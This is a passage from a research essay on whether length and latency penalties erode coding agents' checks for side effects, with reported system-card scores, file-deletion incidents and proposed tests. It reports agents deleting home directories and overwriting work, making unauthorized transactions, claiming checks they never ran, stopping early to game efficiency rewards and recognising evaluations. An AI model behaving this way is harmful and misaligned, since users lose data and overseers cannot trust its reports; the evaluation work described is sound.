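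The formula for $n_x$ is a simplification. A worker that chooses a new action each time it finishes the last one would, in the long run, return quick and slow actions in the proportions the model chose them. In that case, the bias comes from time limits and from updating the model before the slow results arrive. MiniMax describes the second problem, in which a trainer that takes whichever rollout finishes first sees mostly short, easy tasks early in training and a cluster of hard ones later. To solve this, MiniMax lets the trainer take finished rollouts only from the front of the queue, for example the first 30%, and makes it wait for the slow ones there before moving on.

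Weighting by duration improved the best programs by an average of 3.85% over the same algorithm without it. In one comparison, the model found a slower method that scored 0.67 instead of 0.62. Running times still fell during training, because programs that performed well also tended to be fast.

These slow actions were attempts at the task itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction preserves checks. The correction would matter more for a full test run than for `git status`, which is too quick for the bias to affect it much. It also makes no difference when a check pushes the rollout past a time limit and training then excludes the rollout.

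### What developers have observed

Most of these effects on checking are predictions from arithmetic. The few direct observations are mainly of models rechecking their own reasoning without looking at the environment.

Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2 Thinking, with a method called Toggle, which alternates between phases with and without a token budget. The model's output shrank by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated verifications in its reasoning decreased substantially, though the report doesn't say by how much. This is the clearest evidence that a budget reduces checking of some kind, but the reduction seems to have done little harm. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes similar training of two small models on mathematics. The models showed some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that greatly worried the researchers.

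*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines a change to a program and reports any bugs the change probably introduced. The researchers wanted it to finish before users lost interest, so they measured how long users of an early version waited before switching to something else. They based the latency penalty on those times. It was close to 0 for an instant answer and rose, up to 1, with the share of users who would already have left. They estimated each rollout's latency from its number of tokens and turns.

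Training SWE-check with this penalty from the start tended to make it extremely fast but shallow, so it met the speed target but missed real bugs. SWE-check inspects someone else's code change rather than the results of its own actions, but it still shows that a speed reward can make inspection worse, even when inspection is the agent's entire job. An agent whose main job is to add a discount argument has even less reason to keep looking.

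Agents also commonly check too much. Cognition, the company behind the Devin coding agent, trained SWE-1.6 with about a hundred times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as its predecessor. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that the model scored 11% higher on SWE-bench Pro, but that it also overthought, reasoned in loops and verified its own work excessively. They noticed these problems while using the model themselves and don't count how many of the checks were useless, but they do say that users may have to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. Cerebras, which runs the released version of the model, says that this version loops far less and makes parallel calls far more often. These changes could have removed useful checks as well as useless ones.

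*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern in written reasoning. As training went on, models gave longer answers to problems they could already solve, with more words that signal verification or hesitation. That behaviour helps when a model is unsure, but it had spread to problems with little uncertainty. Length penalties reduce this waste, so dropping them would be a poor solution. The developer needs to keep penalties low enough that useful checks are still worthwhile, but high enough to discourage unnecessary ones.

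### Making room for useful checks

Checking once after several actions is the easiest remedy, because it works under any of these pressures. In the ordinary task, one `git status` after ten state-changing actions is worth about nine times as much as one after a single action, and takes about the same number of steps and tokens and the same amount of time. Commands that delete data and changes that later work depends on still need their own checks.

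Developers can also give the agent better tools for checking. An early version of SWE-check kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. Feng and colleagues realised that it had no efficient way to do this, so they added tools for finding definitions and references and trained it again. An equivalent tool for finding damage the agent itself has caused would be a single command that lists everything that has changed since the task began, including ignored files and files outside the project.

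Another option is to exempt read-only calls from the penalty. The developer would leave each call and its output out of $x$, and the harness would not count the call as a step. The agent could then check its work without penalty, but nothing would discourage it from running `git status` twenty times. It could even move its reasoning into exempt commands, for example by printing notes to itself. Cursor saw Composer leave long reasoning in code comments, though it doesn't attribute this to the length penalty. A safer rule would exempt only the first relevant check after each mutating action and penalize the rest. The agent would gain nothing by splitting its edits to get more exempt checks, because an exempt check earns no reward. The developer would still need to judge from each shell command's effects whether it is exempt.

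A third approach is to reward efficiency only when the agent succeeds. If failed rollouts are also penalized for length, the agent can improve its score by failing sooner. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this problem in a model that controls how long another model reasons. The controller could avoid a simple penalty for going over budget by stopping before the question was solved. The paper's reward therefore starts at 1 for a correct answer and falls towards $1-\alpha$ as the answer goes further over budget, where $\alpha$ is the largest deduction. For a wrong answer, it starts at 0 and falls towards $-\alpha$ if the answer goes over budget or leaves much of the budget unused. A coding agent trained this way would lose reward for finishing early with a mistake that a check could have caught.

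*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent that searches for answers, and rewards savings only when the answer is correct:

$$R_{\text{abs}} = \mathbb{I}_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{B_{\text{total}} - B_{\text{used}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the total budget and the amount used. The method multiplies this quantity by a comparison with the other correct rollouts in the group. It then weights the whole efficiency reward according to how often the group's answers were correct.

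Whether this protects checks for side effects depends on the grader's criteria for correctness. The table shows $R_{\text{abs}}$ for the billing task with a budget of 10 calls.

| Rollout | Calls | Savings reward if the grader only runs the tests | Savings reward if the grader examines the final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| formatted one file and stopped | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| formatted everything and stopped | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |
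| formatted everything, found the damage and repaired it | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the grader only runs the tests, the careless rollout earns twice the efficiency reward of the one that repaired the damage. Training would then discourage the check, whereas without an efficiency reward it would have been neutral. Developers should therefore be wary of rewarding efficiency until the grader can detect damage.

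*Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* penalizes only the tokens that a model writes after its first correct answer, to encourage verification only when it helps. The equivalent for an agent would be to penalize only calls made once the environment is in the right state. A check that leads to a repair would carry no penalty, because the environment is still damaged when the agent runs it, while a check that confirms clean work would carry the full penalty $c$. The agent doesn't know in advance which kind it is running, so if the chance of damage is $p$, the expected penalty is $(1-p)c$. That is 98% of the full penalty when $p = 0.02$, and still 70% in a very hazardous environment where $p = 0.3$. The rule is useful for reducing repeated checks but does little to encourage the first one.

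Budgets that rise with risk target the problem more directly. A task that edits a scratch file might get no extra calls, while a database migration gets five. The developer should set the allowance from the task itself, for instance from the mutating actions in a known good solution. If the allowance grew with each risky command the agent ran, the agent could run risky commands to get more calls. Telling the agent roughly how risky its actions are would also help, since Ding and colleagues found that agents made better use of tests when the prompt included estimated probabilities. This remedy is untested for checks after an action, and it relies on the developer estimating risk reasonably well.

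The timing of a penalty also matters. Feng and colleagues got a stronger model by training in two phases. In the first, much longer phase, they rewarded only finding bugs. In the second, they added the latency penalty. At first the model became faster with almost no loss of performance. As latency fell further, performance declined more noticeably, so the researchers could choose where to stop. A developer could likewise teach an agent to make checks in hazard environments before penalizing length. The second phase would need to keep some of the hazards, because without them dropping a check would reduce the penalty and never cause a failure.

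Toggle is a similar compromise that alternates between two training phases. In one phase, a response that exceeds a token budget earns nothing, but only on problems that the model already solves more often than a set threshold. In the other, the model can use the full token limit. The budget for each problem is based on the lengths of the model's correct responses at the start of training and does not change afterward. If an agent rarely checked at the start, this budget would leave little room for the checks it learned later, so the developer should measure the budget again after the agent has learned them.

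## What agents trained to protect existing work have learned

Since at least November 2025, OpenAI has trained its Codex models to leave a user's work alone, and it has published scores for several generations of models. Among deployed agents, this is the closest known training to teaching an agent to inspect its environment. But it rewards an agent for preserving files, which the agent can often do without looking at them.

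### Conflicting edits from a simulated user

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model to protect existing work because Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the rollout. Even a simple request such as "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files.

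OpenAI therefore added a model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned reward if it didn't revert them. In the billing example, the simulated user might rewrite part of `price()` while the agent runs the tests. The agent would then find code it didn't write in a file it was still editing, and would lose the reward if it restored its own version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new instructions in the Codex command-line program that tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it continues.

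OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on avoiding destructive actions. It also scores them on the harder task of undoing their own changes after a long rollout while keeping the user's.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own changes perfectly reverted | User's work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
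| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

It's hard to say how much of the rise in the first column came from the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the model that introduced this training, so it was probably trained in a similar way, and GPT-5.3-Codex also had the new instructions. A clean comparison would require training two copies of one model, only one of them with conflicting edits.

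### Undoing only the agent's own changes

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance but almost always failed at reversion. There, it kept the user's work in only 8% of cases, so it seems to have undone too much. An agent that had learned never to revert anything would have kept that work nearly every time. Whatever GPT-5.3-Codex had learned about leaving user edits alone didn't carry over to a task where it had to revert something.

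The billing hazard described earlier has the same difficulty. The user and the formatter have both changed the style page, so the agent can't restore the whole file. It has to read the diff, work out which changes are its own, and revert only those.

In a long rollout, the agent may lose the record of its edits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and later models can work across several context windows by compaction, which shortens the earlier history and may remove the details of an edit. The formatter's side effect would never have been in the transcript.

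OpenAI responded by also training its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfect reversion, up from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its score for preserving user work barely rose. If a perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, as the name suggests, GPT-5.4 Thinking correctly undid its own changes in about a third of the cases where it preserved the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths. The main gain was therefore in identifying and removing the agent's own changes.

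This is the most encouraging of OpenAI's results for anyone who wants to train inspection, because an agent can rarely undo its own work precisely without checking the state of the files. But it doesn't show that agents inspect habitually, since the task requires a reversion and so gives the agent an obvious reason to look. Nothing in the original billing request would prompt it to look for a damaged style page. GPT-5.5 also failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases, although OpenAI chose these cases to be challenging.

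### Training in place of cautious prompts

The earlier avoidance scores come from models that had extra instructions to be careful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even without such instructions, partly so that they could work more independently. The evaluation places user changes and data in the task environment and tests whether the agent overwrites them. A second score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly.

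| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol's avoidance score is five points lower than GPT-5.5's, but this may not mean much. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but if there were 200, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. GPT-5.5's score also differs between cards, from 0.90 in one to 0.88 in the next, and OpenAI warns that such values vary between versions of a model. Training probably replaced most or all of what the prompts had contributed. This matters because a habit, as defined earlier, has to appear without prompting.

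Half of the runs in which GPT-5.5 overwrote nothing still failed the task, as did 47% of Sol's. Avoidance alone is a poor measure of careful work, because an agent that did nothing would score 1.00 in the first column and 0 in the second. The combined score removes that problem but depends on both carefulness and ability, so Luna could score lower because it damages more, solves fewer tasks, or both.

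An agent that avoids overwriting existing work can still go wrong in other ways. In separate tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

### The home-directory deletions

Within a week of that card's release, OpenAI was investigating reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records the best-known case. The investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. A subagent had reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and run `rm -rf` on the whole directory.

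Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation, written by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky commands. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

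Sottiaux's statement doesn't list the commands, but two lines are enough to produce this error:

```
HOME=/tmp/build ./run-tests.sh    # changes HOME for this command only
rm -rf "$HOME"                    # HOME is the real home directory again
```

An agent that runs these commands is trying to delete its own temporary files but misidentifies which files are its own. Failed reversions involve the same mistake. The conflicting-edit training wouldn't obviously help here, though, because no user edit appears during the rollout and the agent isn't trying to revert anything.

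Checking afterwards would be too late, because the damage can't be undone without a backup. A single call to run `echo "$HOME"` first would have exposed the mistake. The default sandbox, which OpenAI designed to keep file edits inside the current project, could also have prevented the damage.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes complaints from three developers. One of them, Joey Kudish, said the model had completed the task correctly and then begun a clean-up. Agents in the parser runs that Zou and colleagues studied also spoiled finished work while tidying up. Clean-up seems to be a good stage for hazards in training, because the agent has already run its tests and has little reason to run them again.

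The reports don't give a rate, but Sottiaux spoke of "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. The problem isn't specific to OpenAI, since Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a comparable accident with an Anthropic model.

OpenAI's first response relied mostly on changes outside the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plans to update the instructions Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it.

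Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists similar measures and adds that OpenAI reportedly used further reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. It doesn't describe what that training rewarded or how well it worked. The model might have learned to confirm what a variable contains, to stop reusing `HOME`, or just to delete less. Only confirming the variable's contents would be a form of inspection, and the model would do it before acting.

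Verifying deletions is a quick, predictable check that belongs in the harness. It would not help with the formatter, whose command doesn't look dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra in workplace tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different kind of test, in which the agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent caused selected kinds of unintended outcome. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

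| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Astra caused far fewer of these outcomes, even without the confirmation policy. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had trained it to take care over consequential actions and to follow the policy. The policy alone also reduced Sol's destructive actions to zero. An agent that asks before deleting a customer record protects the record, but it leaves the decision to the user, who may know less than the agent about what the command will do.

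If a test contains 300 opportunities for a destructive action and none occurs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI notes that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

The card also reports a coding test in which OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, had each model continue from the same point, and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for Sol. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, which works for overreach because a model often discusses it before acting, but would probably miss an accident that the model never noticed. A language model supplied the tool output, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed project. If it instead made up a plausible result for `ruff format`,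 there would be no damaged style page to find.

In another test, Sol made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as Astra, including claims to have verified things it hadn't. Users can therefore put more trust in Astra when it says "I checked the other files". But the result doesn't show that Astra checks them more often, since a model can also become more honest by not claiming to have checked.

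Accidents have not stopped with the newer generation. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a Codex user called lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family, for more than $10,000 of damage. This is a single unverified complaint, so it is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen.

### Looking and refraining

An agent can preserve files by finding out what they contain or by leaving them alone. Suppose the user adds a sentence to the style page while the agent is working on `billing.py`. An evaluation like OpenAI's would treat these five agents as follows:

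| What the agent does | Looks at the style page? | Avoids overwriting | Also completes the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| finishes the work, reads the page's diff and keeps the sentence | yes | passes | passes |
| edits only `billing.py` and finishes | no | passes | passes |
| sees the page listed as modified, stops and asks | no | passes | fails, if nobody answers |
| does nothing | no | passes | fails |
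| finishes the work, then restores the whole page | no | fails | fails |

Requiring a correct result rules out the agent that does nothing, but it doesn't distinguish the agent that looks from the one that never looks. The one that never looks makes fewer calls, so training that penalizes length will favour it. The avoidance score can therefore rise whether inspection increases, decreases or stays the same. A count of read-only calls would show which happened, but the published scores don't include one.

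Some conflicts force an agent to look. If the user changes the function that the agent is editing, an edit based on the old text may fail, and the agent has to read the file again. But the error message prompts that check. An agent that rewrites the whole file from memory gets no error and destroys the user's version, so the reward discourages doing this. This teaches the agent to reread a file before writing to it, which is useful but wouldn't reveal side effects in other files.

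This training could make one kind of inspection less effective. An agent that has met hundreds of simulated users will tend to assume that the user made any unexpected change. OpenAI wants agents to protect user changes by default, which is sensible because users often edit their own projects. But the formatter's change to the style page is also unexpected. The agent might run `git status`, see the page listed, conclude that the user has been editing it, and leave the damage in place. Practice at reverting changes should counteract this, since the agent then has to recognise its own changes. In the billing hazard, the user and the formatter both change the style page, so it would test this directly.

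### Small agents trained on the effects of their tools

The OpenAI cards give scores but few details. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe a much smaller experiment in full, which allows a closer look at what such training teaches. They fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters on worked examples, using supervised training without reinforcement learning.

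EffectWorld, a simulated world, labels each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, writes data that the agent can correct later, or makes a change that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Each tool also lists the records it reads and writes. A program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the world and applies three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat a write if that would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it.

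No rule requires the agent to read a record after writing to it, and the training discourages doing so. To produce examples of inefficient work, Kovalenko and Redchych generate plans with unnecessary calls, including plans that reread a record after changing it. The model learns from the efficient versions, which leave those calls out. This is reasonable if a successful call always does what it reports, and the researchers leave tools that fail or time out to future work. In a project with the misbehaving formatter, an agent trained this way would learn to skip the one call that reveals the damage.

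The simulated training tasks all came from an office assistant that handles email, calendars and tasks. The researchers mixed them with about 15,000 examples from public collections of tool use, then tested the agents on new office tasks and on an online shop whose tools they had never seen. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Measure | Office, before | Office, after | Shop, before | Shop, after |
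| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tasks completed | 52.6% | 99.2% | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| tasks in which the agent changed something unrelated | 10.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| irreversible calls without confirmation | 94 | at most 2 | 7 | 24 |
| tokens written per task | 280 | 111 | 336 | 121 |

On familiar tools, the training nearly eliminated unrelated changes and unconfirmed actions. In the shop, the agent completed more tasks with about a third of the tokens, but it caused more damage than it had before training. It remained economical with the shop's new tools, but much of its caution didn't carry over.

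In the clearest example, the agent is asked to change the delivery address of an order, which requires reading the order first. After training, success fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the training data, because the agents skipped the read. When asked to buy something, the trained agents paid without confirmation in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. If the user then objected to the wording of the answer, they bought the item again. Three smaller or different models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after the same training.

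Kovalenko and Redchych think the agent had learned to associate confirming with particular tool names. They tried writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. A coding agent could similarly learn to run `git diff` after `ruff` but not after an unfamiliar migration tool.

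Training against bad actions had serious drawbacks. One method, which contrasts a good action with a bad one, cut unconfirmed calls in the shop to 5, but the agent completed only 67.1% of the tasks, compared with 83.7% for a version given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. With another method, which directly lowers the probability of bad actions, the agent changed unrelated items in 20.7% of tasks instead of 5.9%. Training on good examples worked better, but the agent learned only the behaviour they showed. None of the training taught the agent to ask which contact the user meant when two had the same first name.

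These are small models trained on short tasks, in which the best plan takes about two calls, so the results give little evidence of how a model like Astra would behave with an unfamiliar tool. Reinforcement learning might also generalise better, since the agent would experience the consequences of its own choices. Still, in both sets of results, protective behaviour failed to carry over to a related task. GPT-5.3-Codex respected user edits but failed to do so when it had to revert something, and the small agents read records before changing them but didn't do this when the records belonged to a shop.

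Kovalenko and Redchych propose using their replay program as a reward for reinforcement learning. The program already detects unrelated changes, so it could check the final state for damage. To teach agents to inspect the environment after they act, EffectWorld would also need tools whose real effects sometimes differ from their labels, and the efficient examples would have to keep the reads that catch the difference.

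## How to test whether the habit is real and carries over

Scores like OpenAI's can rise even if an agent doesn't look at the files it preserves. A test of the habit must therefore count checks separately from their results. It must also show that the agent uses what it sees and keeps checking outside its training environments.

### Four measures

Suppose an environment records every change an agent makes. A mutating action counts as checked if a relevant check follows it before the run ends, so one `git status` can cover ten edits. If the action did no harm, a check is relevant if it would have revealed the damage had there been any. The four measures are:

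$$P_{\text{check}} = P(\text{relevant check} \mid \text{mutating action})$$

$$P_{\text{detect}} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{damage, evidence displayed})$$

$$P_{\text{repair}} = P(\text{damage gone, user's work intact} \mid \text{damage})$$

$$P_{\text{false}} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no damage, relevant check})$$

An alarm means that the agent treats something as damage by investigating it, trying to repair it or warning the user.

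In this invented example, two agents each attempt the billing task 200 times with the formatter hazard and 200 times in matched copies without it. Only the formatting command counts as a mutating action.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $P_{\text{check}}$, with the hazard | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| $P_{\text{detect}}$ | 108 of 120 (90%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| $P_{\text{repair}}$ | 96 of 200 (48%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
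| $P_{\text{false}}$, in 120 checked runs without the hazard | 6 of 120 (5%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |

Both agents run `git diff` equally often, but only A uses the output. B ends a tenth of its checked runs with a vague warning that some files may have changed, regardless of what the diff showed. A's detection rate is 85 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, while B's two rates are equal.

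Real models can differ in a similar way. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) gave six models a tool for reading a patient's chart, altered the chart behind the tool, and scored how well their answers responded to the change. All six called the tool about seven or eight times per case, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.050. The models were reading patient records, not inspecting their own work, but the result shows why counting tool calls isn't enough.

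Deciding what counts as an alarm can be hard. Kraishan first asked a language model to sort agents' reactions into ignoring a problem, acknowledging it, or noticing it and explaining it away. The model's labels agreed poorly with a human's (kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the question was only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, kappa rose to 0.69, and the labels matched 85.9% of the time. Where possible, a test should use actions rather than labels, such as whether the agent opened the diff or changed the page. Any human or model that judges the transcripts shouldn't know which runs contained the hazard.

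### Changing the output of a check

The output swap suggested earlier for assigning credit is also the most direct test for empty checks. The developer saves a run just as the agent requests a check, then continues it once with output that shows damage and once with output that doesn't. Over many saved runs, the effect of the output is:

$$\Delta = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{damage shown}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no damage shown})$$

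$\Delta$ should be near 1 for an agent that uses its checks and near 0 for one whose checks are empty. The files must match the output, or an agent that reads about a damaged style page will open it and find nothing wrong. The easiest way to ensure this is to change the files and let the command report the changes. A third version could make the check fail with an error. An agent that needs the information should then try another command, while one following a routine will probably carry on.

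Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, used altered outputs to study why small agents repeat a call they have just watched fail. Six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters worked with simulated office tools. Gumaan froze each task before a call that would fail, for example because it lacked an argument, and compared the probability of that call before and after the attempt:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

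Here $C$ is the transcript before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message and $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the call. $G$ should be positive if the model learns from the error, but it was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average.

Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, which left 83% of the effect in place. Most of the increase therefore came from the call's text being in the transcript, where the model could copy it. In another version, the message reported success. The smallest model was the only one reliably less likely to repeat the call after the error than after the success message.

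This resembles an empty check, because the evidence is in the transcript but does little to improve the next action. However, repeating the exact call would usually be a mistake after a success too, so the comparison can't fully separate models that understand the message from those that don't. Swapping the output of `git diff` is a better test because the two outputs require different actions.

The effect also weakened as models from the same family got larger, and Gumaan tested none above 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models in *Don't Mask the Environment* almost never repeated a failed command after reinforcement learning. So we shouldn't assume that large coding agents ignore what they see, but running the output-swap test can show whether they do.

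### Changing the surroundings

Removing the hazards from a matched copy of each task tests the environment as well as the agent. The two versions should look the same until the agent first sees evidence of damage, so up to that point it should check equally often in both. If it checks more often in the hazardous version before then, something is revealing the hazard early.

The developer should also measure how often the agent checks its work in ordinary projects that weren't built for training. The agent may reasonably check less often there if it correctly judges that the risk is lower. To test whether this explains a lower rate, the developer can hide one of the training hazards in an ordinary project. If the agent checks after running `tidy` in a project that resembles its training but not in the ordinary one, it has probably learned to recognise the training environment.

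Comparing how often the agent checks in different settings avoids relying on what it writes. Searching transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would miss some cases, because a model can believe it is being evaluated without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text, which helped reveal such cases in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem may be growing, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

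To test transfer to new hazards, the developer should keep whole categories out of training. *AgentRobustBench* did this with 22 kinds of disturbance, training on 16 and reserving all six kinds of runtime error for the test. It compared the resulting model with one trained the same way on undisturbed data. Both models were about 64% accurate on undisturbed tasks, so general improvement doesn't explain why the model trained on disturbances handled runtime errors better. Retrying was enough to handle all six kinds of error, but a test of checking should reserve hazards that require different checks. For example, an agent could train on damaged project files, then be tested on a database update that changes too many rows.

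The developer should vary the tools separately from the hazards, because the small agents that Kovalenko and Redchych trained lost much of their caution in a shop with unfamiliar tools. Testing a familiar hazard with a new tool, and a new hazard with a familiar tool, would show which change causes the loss of caution.

A tighter step limit shows whether the agent prioritizes its checks. Suppose a task has twelve actions that change the environment, including one risky database migration, and the agent knows it has room for only two checks. An agent with good judgement should use one on the migration and perhaps save the other for the end. If it uses both after the first two small edits, it is probably following a routine. An agent that skips every check is harder to interpret, because skipping them all can be the best choice when the limit is very tight.

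Finally, the developer should test the agent in a harness with different tool names, instructions and output formats from the training harness. The harness alone can have a large effect on behavior. When Gumaan ran a model with half a billion parameters on 24 tasks without restrictions, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed calls from the transcript raised this to 80%, because the model saw the same context as before and always chose its most likely continuation. Blocking repeats during generation lowered it to 8%. The developer should therefore also run the untrained model in each harness and compare the gains from training across harnesses.

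Together, the tests separate three explanations for a high check rate:

| Test | Habit | Empty check | Recognition of the training environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| change the output | the agent's next actions change | little changes | next actions may change in familiar environments |
| use ordinary projects | the agent still checks risky actions | the agent still runs the commands | checks fall to near the untrained rate |
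| use new hazards and tools | the agent chooses suitable checks | the agent runs its usual commands | checks fall if the setting looks unfamiliar |
| tighten the step limit | checks remain after the riskiest actions | the remaining checks ignore risk | no clear prediction |
| replace the harness | most of the gain remains | the commands remain, but without effect | most of the gain disappears |

An agent can show more than one pattern. It might use its checks well in training environments and rarely check anywhere else.

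### Would the habit carry over?

The closest broad evidence comes from alignment training, which tries to change how a model behaves across many situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
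| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 22% |
| similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas with better explanations of the model's choice | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| more examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice data, which looked much less like the test, did better in the audits. If checking works the same way, an agent trained on a hundred versions of the formatter hazard could do very well on a new version and still ignore a damaged database.

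Lindsey also warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results at reverting its own changes fit this pattern.

In the same Anthropic experiments, broader training did carry over. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to chat-based training also produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas.

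For a coding agent, the equivalent might be examples in which it advises a developer how to verify a migration and explains which kinds of damage each check would miss. Trying this alongside hazard training would take few resources. The quality of the explanations could matter a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

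Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more evidence for transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents tried to improve the geometric mean of gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The leading method for every problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all audits, which ran for up to five turns. Optimising for only one benchmark did not generalise.

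These results are a good reason to expect some transfer if the hazards are varied. But unlike avoiding blackmail, checking work adds steps to every task, so later training that rewards speed would favor skipping the checks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

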